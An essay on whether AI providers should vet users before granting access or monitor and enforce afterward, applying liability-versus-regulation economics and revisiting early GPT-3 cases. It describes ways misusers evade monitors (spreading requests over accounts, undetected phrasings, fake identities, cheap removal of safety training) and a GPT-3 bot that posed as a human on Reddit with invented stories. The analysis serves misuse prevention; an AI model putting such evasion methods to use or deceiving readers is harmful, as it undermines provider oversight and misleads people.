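# Vetting AI access before use versus monitoring and enforcing afterward

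## What does it mean to vet access, and what does it mean to enforce afterward?

A company that offers an AI model to outside users has to decide who may use it and for what. It can vet applicants by checking who they are, or what they plan to do, before giving them access. Or it can let nearly anyone in, watch what they do, and then warn, limit, ban or sue those who break its rules, which is usually called monitoring and enforcement. The choice is older than AI. Banks check customers before opening an account, app stores review programs before listing them, and web hosts mostly wait for complaints.

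The choice is hard for AI models because much of what they can do is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety courses, gives the example of a model that finds security holes in a bank's systems. A genuine security firm would use it to close the holes, but an unknown customer in North Korea might use it to break in.

### Why a provider can take access back

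Developers mostly reach a leading model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider, the company that runs the model and controls access to it. Each request contains text and a key that identifies the customer's account. The provider's computers run the model and return its answer. Because every request passes through these computers, the provider can refuse it, record it, slow the customer down, or stop answering that account.

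An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it without the provider. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can no longer monitor a downloaded copy, limit its use, update its safeguards or withdraw it. The refusals trained into the model also don't hold for long. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Others have done something similar to a closed model through the service that lets customers retrain it, but in that case the provider can spot the attempt and cut off the customer.

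In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counts more than three million downloads of the model a month from a single site. A developer could still vet people before giving them the files, but any recipient could share them.

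Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the hosted arrangement and developed much of its theory. An API lets the developer give people use of a model without giving them a file they could copy. In Shevlane's scheme, separating use of the model from possession of the file makes it possible both to vet users and to monitor what they do.

### One developer, two ways in

Suppose that a developer at a small security firm wants a model's help in testing whether flaws in software are really exploitable.

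Under vetting, she starts with an application. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the safeguards on the company's Claude models for approved security work, follows the usual steps. An administrator at her firm submits one application for the whole organization. To verify identity, the firm provides its legal name, address and registration number, and the applicant provides a passport or other government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The firm also describes what its team does and how it will use the model. If the work is offensive, meaning that the team attacks systems with their owners' permission, the firm sends evidence as well, such as testers' certificates or a redacted report from a past job. Anthropic then approves the application, asks for more information, or refuses. It aims to decide on defensive work in two days and on offensive testing in two weeks,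 though heavy demand has made decisions on offensive testing take longer. A firm that is refused can still use the generally available models and may apply again after seven days.

Other providers use different checks. Microsoft asks applicants for its restricted services to select an intended use and give an email address at their organization, and it answers most of them in five to ten business days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* may include a search of business or tax registers and a risk screening. OpenAI gives rejected applicants no further details about the decision, and they can appeal only if their particular verification process allows it.

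Under monitoring, the same developer signs up with an email address and a way to pay, and can send requests the same day. Programs called classifiers scan the traffic and sort it into categories such as harmless and suspect. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for developers who use its Gemini models, authorized employees may review a project that keeps looking suspicious and confirm or correct the classifier's verdict. Google stores prompts and answers for 55 days for this purpose. If the developer's use breaks the rules, Google may email her to ask what she is doing, limit her use for a while, suspend her or, as a last resort, close her account. Its notices of suspension or closure include a link to appeal.

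OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* policy describes much the same sequence, but adds reports from other users as a source of leads and counts past violations toward the penalty. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of violating behavior across the whole account, so a single bad request may not lead to a warning.

Her work now becomes a problem because a request to prove that a flaw is exploitable looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or an attacker. The classifier may well flag her request, and the provider then emails her to ask what the work is for, a question that also appears on the application form. Monitoring postpones that question until a request is flagged, so customers whose requests are never flagged don't have to answer it.

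### What the provider can know

A reviewer who vets an applicant has an identity, a history and a stated purpose to go on, but no conduct, because nothing has happened yet. An investigator who monitors an account has the conduct, often in great detail, and may know little about the person behind it. (Filters that block a single answer as the model produces it belong with monitoring, since they too judge what a user does, although they act before the harm.)

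In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a user's identity matters most for requests in a gray zone. A biology student might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize, but so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system and has split that task into questions that each look innocent. A filter that works from the text alone has to infer the context from what the user wrote, and users can lie. A research institute's confirmation that the user works there is harder to fake.

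That is partly right, but "solve" is a strong word, because confirming that someone works at a laboratory doesn't establish what they intend to do. Wybitul's scheme is also an untested design. If an approved scientist lied on the form, only their conduct can expose it.

Conduct can be hard to see, though. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers, so an investigator has little to review. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists another threat, in which a user spreads queries over many accounts under false identities. No single account then has to look unusual. Strict identity checks make this harder, which is one way vetting helps monitoring.

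### The person, the organization and the application

Vetting a customer can mean checking the person who applies, the organization that will hold the account, or the application the customer builds on the model. A provider that approves one may still need to check the others.

Vetting a person mostly means checking documents. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organization, presumably to stop one person from verifying dozens of accounts for others. Vetting an organization is modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) check at a bank, which must verify a customer's identity and, for a company, the identity of its owners. AI providers usually do less. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon can all trace requests to an authenticated account, but notes that this falls short of what regulators mean by KYC.

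Vetting the application means asking what the product does, who will use it and how freely those users can instruct the model. OpenAI did this for software built on its GPT-3 language models from 2020. Anthropic does it today for security work. A developer's firm that is approved can run tests on its own code and systems, but needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to clients. The firm may apply to offer a service in which its own staff run the model and clients receive only the finished report. It cannot yet apply to offer a product in which clients type their own requests, probably because Anthropic has never checked those clients and the vetted firm may know little more about them.

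Every kind of approval leaves some such gap. An honest company can have a dishonest employee, and someone who steals an API key can do whatever its owner could. A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic therefore requires security measures for accounts in its cyber program, including multi-factor authentication and replacing API keys at least every seven days.

### Errors and delays

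Both systems make mistakes, and the same vocabulary serves for both.

A false negative is a harmful user or use that a check lets through, such as a fraudster who passes an identity check with a borrowed passport or a request for a phishing email that a classifier labels as marketing.

A false positive is a legitimate user or use that a check blocks. If a small testing firm has no recognized accreditation or similar proof, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least one year old, so an honest firm founded eight months ago would fail. Monitoring produces false positives too. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is a little over a tenth of the appeals and well under one percent of the bans. The overturned bans are only the errors that somebody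 caught, and nobody outside the company can tell how many other users wrongly lost an account and did not appeal.

The base rate is the share of all applicants or users who are malicious. If 10 applicants in 1,000 mean harm, the base rate is 1 percent. It affects how a check works in practice more than any other number does. A check that stops nine of those ten and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the 990 honest applicants turns away about 59 people, about 50 of whom are honest.

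The same arithmetic applies to automated flags. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, reports recall (the share of harmful messages that the service flags) and the share of harmless messages it flags by mistake. The paper then recalculates what share of flags would be right if only 1, 5 or 10 percent of messages were harmful. It explains that a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages makes a detector look far more trustworthy than it will be in ordinary use, where harm is rare.

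Detection delay is the time between the first misuse and the action that stops it. If an account first asks for ransomware on Monday and loses access on Thursday, the delay is three days. There is no delay when vetting prevents the misuse, but if a provider approves someone who then misuses the system, it has to catch them through monitoring. That may take longer than usual if the provider watches its approved customers less closely.

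### Tiered access

Most providers combine vetting with later enforcement, usually through tiered access, which gives more capable or less restricted models only to users who pass stricter checks. Any customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can use most of the models sold there, but must register to use certain models or to get permission to turn off the content filters or change the abuse monitoring. Toh and Jain would go further and put regulators in charge of the tiers. Anonymous users could use only deliberately limited teaching models, research users would have to identify themselves, and only vetted organizations could use the strongest systems.

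Vetting can partly replace monitoring or be combined with it. At Microsoft, a customer who passes the check may get less monitoring. At Anthropic, customers who join the cyber program generally have to let the company retain their data to look for misuse, although some organizations with an existing exemption do not. Microsoft's arrangement makes sense if the vetting is very good, and Anthropic's makes sense if it is not. Google also varies its monitoring by model. On its cloud service, it logs a customer's prompts for ordinary models only after a classifier has found something suspicious, but for a short list of advanced models, including Claude used under Anthropic's cyber program, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days.

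Four measures help in choosing between vetting and monitoring, or in deciding how to mix them. The first is how much misuse each lets through, counting both the number of people who misuse the model and the harm they do, since one attack on a power grid does more harm than a great deal of spam. The second is the burden each imposes, which includes the provider's spending on staff and software, the days that honest applicants wait, mistaken refusals, and the loss of privacy when a company can connect a passport to everything its holder has asked a model. The third is competitive pressure, because a provider with strict checks may lose customers to a laxer rival and then drop the checks. The fourth is detection, meaning the share of misuse that the provider notices and how long it takes to act.

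## When does checking beforehand beat acting afterward, in theory?

Economists studied this choice as a question about accidents long before anyone sold access to a language model. To reduce explosions, a government can make a factory meet safety rules before it opens (regulation), or let it open and make the owner pay for any harm (liability). Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party is likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

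Vetting resembles regulation, since an applicant has to satisfy the provider before doing anything. Bans and lawsuits resemble liability, since they follow conduct. But bans differ from liability in how they work. Shavell wrote about careless people, whom liability influences only through the prospect of having to pay. A ban can deter people too, but it also stops users whom no threat would deter.

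### Shavell's four conditions, applied to a provider

Knowledge matters because a rule made in advance has to cover people whom the rule-maker can't tell apart. Shavell shows this in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model, people spend money on care to make an accident less likely, and they differ in how much harm their accident would do. Someone who knows how much harm they would do and expects to pay for all of it will spend the right amount without being told to. A regulator who doesn't know has to set one standard for everyone, and the best single standard suits a person of average risk, so safer people spend too much on care and more dangerous people spend too little.

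The tester at the small security firm knows whose systems she is attacking and with what permission, and the provider usually doesn't. A single rule for everyone who asks about exploits would obstruct her work and still be too loose for the worst applicants. This favors letting users in and correcting them later. The argument is much weaker for malicious users, who know their own plans but don't want to use that knowledge to avoid harm.

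Sometimes the provider knows more about the risk than the customer does. It has tested the model and seen abuse on other accounts, whereas a customer may have little idea how far an automated agent can stray from its instructions. Shavell extended his model to cover a regulator who knows something about the risk that the parties don't. If the parties underestimate the risk, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for the harm, and a rule can correct that.

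The ability to pay also matters. In the model, a party with assets y who faces a lawsuit with probability q behaves as though the harm h were only q × min(h, y). For example, a user who could cause $1 million of damage, owns $20,000 and has a one in ten chance of being sued will take as much care as someone who expects to pay $2,000.

A banned user loses whatever the account was worth to him. A company whose product runs on the model may lose most of its business, while a fraudster who opened an account yesterday loses a few dollars of credit and the few minutes it took to sign up. The threat of a ban therefore works well mainly on established customers, who were probably less of a risk anyway.

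Shavell argues that wrongdoers escape lawsuits when victims can't trace the harm to its source, when the harm appears only years later, or when it is spread across so many people that no victim finds it worth suing. Much AI misuse fits this description. A phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and a thousand people who each lose $50 are unlikely to sue. A provider is in a better position than the victims because it may have a record of the request, but the record helps only if the provider keeps it and can trace the account to a real person.

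Acting afterward is generally cheaper to administer. Courts spend money on a case only when somebody has caused harm, while a regulator bears the cost of its rules whether or not anyone does. The advantage is smaller for an AI provider, because its classifiers scan traffic even when nobody is misbehaving. But having a program read a request costs much less than having a person read an application, and human investigators need to look only at what the program flags.

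Shavell thought the law already roughly followed this logic. Someone who fells a tree onto a neighbor's garage faces a claim for damages, but didn't need approval to cut it down. Society regulates the transport of explosives and many health and environmental risks beforehand because the danger is obvious, the harm could exceed what the responsible party owns, or victims could never trace the harm to its source. Most use of a language model looks like the tree case, while help with growing a dangerous virus looks much more like transporting explosives.

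### When the two work better together

Shavell's model allows regulation beforehand to be combined with liability afterward. In his numerical example, the harm that each party might cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and without liability, a regulator should require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If everyone has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued after an accident, the regulator should require only $70. The threat of a suit already leads nearly everyone to spend more than that, so the requirement affects only those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of a suit is 50 percent, the threat is so weak that the best requirement returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

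A provider that finds and punishes abuse well can therefore require less of its applicants. The result for weak threats of punishment doesn't carry over, however, because a ban ends the misuse on that account even if it deters nobody.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine regulation with liability. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 1990. In their model, firms can pay for the harm they cause and are always sued, but they don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court later requires. Extra care therefore helps the firm by reducing both the expected damage and the chance of being found negligent.

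If the firm has a fairly good idea of where the court will draw the line, a little extra care buys a lot of protection, and it takes more care than society needs. If the firm has almost no idea, extra care hardly changes its chance of losing, and it may well escape payment anyway, so it takes too little. A safety rule set beforehand makes firms more careful in both situations. It therefore helps where they would have done too little and makes matters worse where they would already have done too much. When a rule does help, Kolstad and colleagues conclude, regulators should generally set it below the level of care that society finally wants, since liability supplies the rest. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, completed the argument by adding one further premise, which they call mild.)

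Uncertainty about what a provider permits mainly affects honest users whose work is close to what is prohibited, since ransomware gangs already know that ransomware is banned. A security tester who can't tell which requests would get her account closed may give up legitimate work to be safe. An application form helps her if approval settles what she may do, but otherwise it only adds to her burden. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make a related case for penalizing people less afterward if they passed a check beforehand, so that fear of penalties doesn't suppress useful activity. Anthropic's cyber program, which relaxes safeguards for approved firms, works partly in this way.

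### Putting a price on vetting

From these models a provider can tell which way each consideration pushes, but it also has to know how far. A simple formula for the net benefit of vetting is:

N·p·s·L − N·c − N(1−p)·f·v

N is the number of applicants, and p is the share of them who are malicious (the base rate). The check stops a share s of the malicious applicants. L is the harm that a malicious user does after being admitted and before the provider stops him. Each review costs c. The check wrongly refuses a share f of legitimate applicants, and each wrongful refusal causes a loss of v. The formula takes the harm that vetting prevents and subtracts the cost of the reviews and the losses from wrongful refusals.

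Suppose 100,000 people apply and 0.1 percent of them, or 100, are malicious. The check stops 80 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest. Each review costs $50, and each wrongful refusal costs $200. These numbers are illustrative.

Vetting then stops 80 malicious applicants and admits 20. It also refuses 4,995 legitimate ones, so only about 1.6 percent of those refused are malicious. The reviews cost $5 million and the wrongful refusals $999,000, for a total of about $6 million. Vetting therefore pays only if the 80 malicious applicants would have done more than about $75,000 of harm each, on average.

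In general, the break-even value of L is (c + (1−p)·f·v) / (p·s). The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Harm per malicious user above which vetting pays |
|---|---|
| No change | $75,000 |
| 1 percent of applicants are malicious | $7,500 |
| A review costs $2 | $15,000 |
| The check wrongly refuses 1 percent of legitimate applicants | $65,000 |
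| A wrongful refusal costs $2,000 | $187,000 |
| The check stops only 20 percent of malicious applicants | $300,000 |

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which a provider is unlikely to know in advance. Wrongful refusals matter relatively little here because reviewing everybody accounts for five-sixths of the cost. They would matter much more if a refusal meant a lost contract or an abandoned research project.

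The formula doesn't specify who bears the costs and the harm. The provider pays for the reviews and loses the refused customers' business, while most of the harm falls on strangers, so a provider that counts only its own money will vet less than it should. A provider can also vet too much if it overestimates L, which should include only the harm that access makes possible. L should exclude, for example, damage that a refused applicant would do anyway with an open-weight model.

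### Harm that a ban can't undo

Whether $75,000 is a high bar depends mostly on how the harm is spread over time. A user running a scam, for example, might do $1,000 of harm a day. If the provider finds him after ten days, he has done $10,000 of harm. Vetting would prevent $800,000 of harm across the 80 such users it stops but cost $6 million, a net loss of about $5.2 million. It would be worth the money only if detection took more than 75 days. A provider worried about this sort of misuse would probably do better to spend the money on finding it sooner.

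Now suppose that each malicious user commits one irreversible act that costs $1 million. Vetting prevents $80 million of harm and comes out about $74 million ahead. Faster detection would not prevent this harm, because it happens before there is anything to detect. The provider has to act earlier, by refusing the applicant or blocking the answer before it reaches the user.

Many harms fall between these cases. A ban ends a scam but doesn't return anyone's savings, and nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. The choice depends on how much of the harm occurs before the provider could realistically react. Similarly, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when victims can be only partially compensated, as with death or serious injury, and that the best policy may add safety rules set beforehand.

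For catastrophic misuse, L is an average over malicious users, most of whom would fail to cause harm. If one in 1,000 would cause $1 billion of harm and the others none, L is $1 million and vetting is well worth its cost. At one in 100,000, L is $10,000 and vetting costs more than it saves. Records of past misuse give little basis for choosing between these two rates, so for the rarest and worst harms the decision depends on a guess about the rate.

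### Applicants adapt, and approved users change

The formula treats s as fixed, but malicious applicants learn how to pass the check. They find out which documents the provider accepts, borrow a passport or register a shell company, and one who succeeds can teach the others. If the share the check stops falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, the provider still pays for every review but gets only a quarter of the benefit.

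The malicious applicants who pass vetting are also likely to be the more capable ones. Suppose that 80 of the 100 malicious applicants are amateurs who would each do $10,000 of harm, and 20 are professionals who would each do $1 million. The average is $208,000, and the formula then gives $16.6 million of harm prevented. But if the check stops the 80 amateurs and admits the 20 professionals, it prevents only $800,000. The refusal rate is 80% in both cases, so a provider that judges its vetting by that rate would not see the difference.

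Some malicious people never apply because they know about the check, so they don't appear in any count of rejected applicants. A provider that turns away very few bad applicants therefore can't conclude that the check is useless.

Approval also goes out of date. An employee with access can move to a less trustworthy employer, a firm can change hands, or a developer can alter an app after a store has approved it. In the example, vetting admits 94,905 legitimate applicants. If thieves steal the API keys of one in 1,000 of these accounts over a year, about 95 accounts will be in malicious hands, more than the 80 that the check kept out. The provider can repeat the check every year, but it must pay for the reviews again, and an annual check will miss a key stolen the week after, which only monitoring can catch.

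### Why a ban needs an identity behind it

The examples so far assume that a ban stops a user for good. But if accounts are free, a banned user can open another. The user in the earlier example does $1,000 of harm a day, and the provider finds him after ten days. If he can return at once under a new name, he does $365,000 of harm in a year and loses 36 accounts. That total is far above the $75,000 at which vetting becomes worthwhile, even though each account does only $10,000 of harm.

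Now suppose he needs sixty days to get another identity that passes the check. He then gets six ten-day periods of access in the year and does $60,000 of harm. The check has cut the harm by more than four-fifths, even though it never detected that he was malicious.

If a misuser is motivated by money, vetting may keep him away altogether. He returns only if an account earns him more before the ban than a new identity costs. Suppose he makes $200 a day. If monitoring takes ten days to detect him, a new identity has to cost more than $2,000 to deter him. If it takes two days, the identity only has to cost more than $400. Vetting raises the price of an identity and monitoring reduces what he can earn from it, so improving one makes the other more effective.

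*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the same problem in online communities. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If nobody can change names, the next person to meet a cheat can punish him, which is enough to sustain cooperation by everyone. If people can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Members can protect themselves by treating every newcomer badly for a while, which puts anyone who takes a new name at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a few participants are malicious, or people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this one.

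A provider can give new accounts low limits and less capable models until they have built up a record, but this distrust burdens honest newcomers. A fee for each new name avoids the distrust but shuts out people who would gain little from joining, and for an AI provider those might well be students. Friedman and Resnick also proposed a certificate that each person can obtain only once and that doesn't reveal the holder's identity. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, similarly trace most failures of accountability online to disposable identities rather than anonymity itself. They suggested giving each person one lasting pseudonym at in-person gatherings.

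Vetting can make bans harder to evade even when it reveals nothing about a person's intentions. A passport is poor evidence that its holder is honest, but most people have only one or two, so a banned user who must show one will find it harder to return. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this effect in a method for estimating risk. The method counts a ban as extra time and effort for an attacker, and testers would measure how much by trying to get around the identity check. The harder it is to return, the more would-be attackers give up. The paper treats restricting access to the model as an extreme response, for when repairing the other safeguards is not enough.

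Identity checks help less against people who can easily get new identities. An intelligence service can supply its staff with identity papers, and others can buy stolen documents to open networks of fraudulent accounts. A ban also applies only at the company that issued it unless providers share their ban lists. Friedman and Resnick proposed that separate communities act as one, so that exclusion from one could mean exclusion from all. Among AI providers, that would make each wrongful ban much more harmful to the person banned.

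### Can monitoring suffice if serious misuse takes many requests?

One argument for relying on monitoring even where the harm would be irreversible is that serious misuse often takes a long time. Someone without much training who wanted to build a weapon might need a model's help hundreds of times, and the provider has to notice only once. Even a monitor that detects only 2 percent of his requests would have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of detecting at least one if he made 200.

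The arithmetic is right if each request has an independent chance of being detected, but a disguise that works once will often work again. Suppose the monitor detects 10 percent of the requests from one attacker in five, while the other four have found a phrasing it never detects. The average detection rate across all five is still 2 percent. After 200 requests each, the monitor has almost certainly caught the first attacker and has missed the other four. It therefore catches 20 percent of attackers, compared with 98 percent in the simple calculation.

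The requests also have to come from one recognizable user. If the attacker spreads his 200 requests over 20 accounts, the monitor has about an 18 percent chance of detecting something on each. The provider closes about four accounts, and he opens four more. To do better, the provider has to know that the accounts belong to the same person. Requiring an identity that is hard to obtain helps establish this, but that requirement is a form of vetting, so the argument for relying on monitoring is strongest when the provider has already vetted its users to some degree.

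False alarms also cause trouble. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. A busy, honest company that sends 10,000 requests a month will collect about ten flags, while the attacker's 200 requests produce about four. The provider can't ban everyone with a flag. It could compare flag rates, since the attacker's is twenty times higher, but he can hide the difference by also sending 10,000 harmless requests. Somebody therefore has to read the flagged requests, which takes time. If a software agent sends all 200 within an hour and a reviewer reaches the flag the next morning, the attacker already has what he wanted by the time the provider catches him.

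Even a 98 percent chance of detecting each attacker may be too low when there are many of them. Out of 200, about four would finish undetected, which is tolerable if they are sending spam but not if they are making a pathogen.

The argument is strongest for slow projects on a single account, where human reviewers see a flag well before the work is complete. It gets weaker as models improve, because a model that can carry out a long task from one instruction needs fewer requests from the user. If three requests are enough, a monitor that flags 2 percent of attackers' requests will catch about 6 percent of attackers. The provider could also monitor the model's intermediate steps, which would give it more chances to stop an attack, provided that it can interrupt the task before it ends.

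## What happened when early language models were open only to approved applicants?

In 2020, OpenAI approved each customer for its language models and each product a customer built on them. By 2023, developers could sign up and launch products without asking. Because one company sold the same kind of service under both systems, the change is close to a natural experiment, though a messy one, since the models, prices and monitoring also changed during those three years.

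### The waitlist and the production review

GPT-3 is a language model that continues the text a user gives it. OpenAI had eventually let anyone download its predecessor, GPT-2, but from June 11, 2020, it offered GPT-3 only through an API, in a private beta limited to people it had accepted. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping the model on its own computers: the service would bring in money, few smaller firms could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. The company couldn't predict what people would build, so it preferred to start with few users and admit more over time.

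Demand far exceeded the number of places. Flowrite's *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* (2020) quotes a statement that OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by late August. A separate program for academics also drew tens of thousands of applicants, of whom OpenAI at first admitted very few, giving priority to research on fairness and representation. Admission therefore depended on OpenAI's capacity and interests as well as on any risk the applicant posed, and the long queues are not evidence that OpenAI was finding dangerous people and keeping them out.

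By September 2020, OpenAI required developers already admitted to the beta to pass a "production review" before any application could go live. Packt's *Going live*, a guide for developers, explains that an application counted as live once more than five people received its output, even if they all worked for the developer's own company. A developer who launched without approval could lose the API key immediately and without warning, and might lose the account permanently.

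Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the use at the time, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

A key factor was how open-ended an application was. OpenAI considered open-ended applications, such as a website that passes whatever a visitor types to GPT-3 and returns the answer, especially easy to misuse. A tool that turns a product's specifications into a two-sentence description is more constrained, since a user can do little else with it. A developer could make an application safer by restricting who could use it, having a person check the output, filtering the text, keeping it to certain topics, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, or monitoring use.

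Several of these safeguards operate only after launch, so OpenAI was in effect vetting developers partly on whether they would police their own users. Its approval gave little protection if a developer's safeguards later stopped working.

### A bot on Reddit

By August 2020, Murat Ayfer, a programmer in Vancouver, had opened a GPT-3 website called Philosopher AI to the public, so OpenAI had either approved it or let it run. Visitors entered a topic and received the model's musings on it. The Next Web's *This Philosopher AI has its own existential questions to answer* (2020) found the site too cautious because it avoided controversial questions. Within weeks, users were complaining that it was not cautious enough. AI Incident Database's *Incident 356* records offensive answers to prompts about feminism and Ethiopia.

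Then someone connected a bot to the site and had it post the output on Reddit as thegentlemetre. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), the bot posted about once a minute for more than a week on a forum with over 30 million members. Many of the comments were harmless, but some promoted conspiracy theories. In reply to a question for people who had once been suicidal, the bot posted a made-up story about being saved by its parents and teachers. Readers gave the story 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

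Strangers found the bot. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* recounts that one Reddit user asked how anybody could write such long posts so quickly. Philip Winston, a software engineer, thought the writing resembled GPT-3's. Another reader connected it to Philosopher AI, partly because a comment contained the stray label "Phil. AI:", and told Ayfer. Ayfer said his bot detection seemed to be broken, and the posts stopped after he worked on it.

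A reviewer could have foreseen this kind of abuse, as Ayfer evidently did, since he had built bot detection. But a reviewer who saw that safeguard in his plans might well have been satisfied. It would have taken a test, repeated after launch, to find out that the safeguard didn't work. Vetting Ayfer himself more closely wouldn't have helped either, because whoever ran the bot was a visitor to his site and needed nobody's approval.

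### AI Dungeon

OpenAI had much more evidence for judging AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah startup. The game launched in December 2019 on GPT-2 and attracted 100,000 players that month. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that players noticed from the early months that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and warned about it online. OpenAI nevertheless gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and promoted the game in its marketing. It also exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use.

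OpenAI said that a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were prompting the game to produce sexual stories about children. But Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed such stories in early 2021, when players published them, and that it approached OpenAI. Each company had a reason to claim the discovery, and both accounts could be true, since Latitude could see what players published and OpenAI could see the API traffic. If the misuse began when the game moved to GPT-3 in July 2020, as the game's earlier history suggests, it went undetected for six to nine months.

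Reviewers could have foreseen the problem in this case because the warnings were already public. OpenAI had the information it needed but still exempted the game from its filters.

Correcting the mistake afterward caused problems for honest players. Latitude says it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked fantasy violence and sex between adults, or build its own in very little time. It rushed out its own. Wired reports complaints that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. Latitude's software also banned some players by mistake, and its staff read private stories that the software had flagged.

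Some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. Latitude had adapted the model to the game by training it on additional stories, and players discovered that some of these contained unsafe material. Latitude removed that material and trained a new model, but says OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe text and still added such text to innocent players' stories. A reviewer who had asked to see Latitude's training data in 2020 might have found part of the problem.

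Filtering was difficult in any case because many permitted stories used much of the same vocabulary as the prohibited ones. A player who had found a security flaw in the game downloaded several hundred thousand adventures and analyzed 188,000 of them. He found words suggesting sexually explicit content in 31 percent. Much of this content may have involved only adults, which Latitude allowed, and such stories were a popular use of the game.

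In August 2021, Latitude stopped reading players' stories and announced an agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). If a request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would no longer block the player and would instead send the request to its own model. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving children, but players could use its model for other content that OpenAI didn't want to produce.

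### A borrowed login

The chatbot service Project December avoided vetting entirely. Its creator, the game designer Jason Rohrer, had been building chatbots on GPT-2 when a Twitter follower sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta (Fagone, *The Jessica Simulation*, 2021). Rohrer opened the service to the public in the summer of 2020. For $5, anyone could talk to its ready-made characters or create one from a short description and a sample of its speech. A man in Canada used it to imitate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, and felt that the conversations eased his grief.

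The service was so open-ended that a reviewer applying OpenAI's criteria would probably have refused it or demanded changes, but it never went through review. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that his work had been possible only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". Yet for about a year, every GPT-3 conversation on his site ran on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI intervened in the summer of 2021, after the *San Francisco Chronicle* published Fagone's story and the site became popular. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), Rohrer had asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the *Chronicle* story, OpenAI told him it was worried that people could train racist or overtly sexual chatbots. Rohrer said it also feared that a depressed user might ask a bot whether to kill himself and act on the answer. OpenAI wanted him to record conversations and flag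 suspicious ones. He refused, calling this a gross violation of privacy, and OpenAI began cutting off his access.

Project December is evidence of how easily a developer could evade the checks. With one borrowed login, the developer got past both the waitlist and the production review, and OpenAI appears to have learned of the service from a newspaper story and the developer's own request. The case doesn't establish that the service hurt anyone, and its best-known user was grateful for it.

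Philosopher AI, AI Dungeon and Project December were all open-ended, which fits OpenAI's judgment that open-ended applications were the riskiest. But these well-known cases are a skewed sample, because journalists write about chatbots and games that they and their readers can try. A constrained business tool used for spam would have attracted less attention. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, according to VentureBeat, and three cases can't establish how many of the others went wrong.

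### OpenAI removes the checks

OpenAI ended the waitlist on November 18, 2021. Developers in supported countries could sign up and begin experimenting the same day, but they still needed approval before launching a product. OpenAI (2021) credited progress on its safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter for developers, and systems for reviewing applications and monitoring use.

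OpenAI tightened its content rules at the same time as it opened access to more people. The rules prohibited hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, political campaigning, spam, deception, malware and adult material. OpenAI said it was banning adult material because its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. AI Dungeon had run into the same difficulty seven months earlier.

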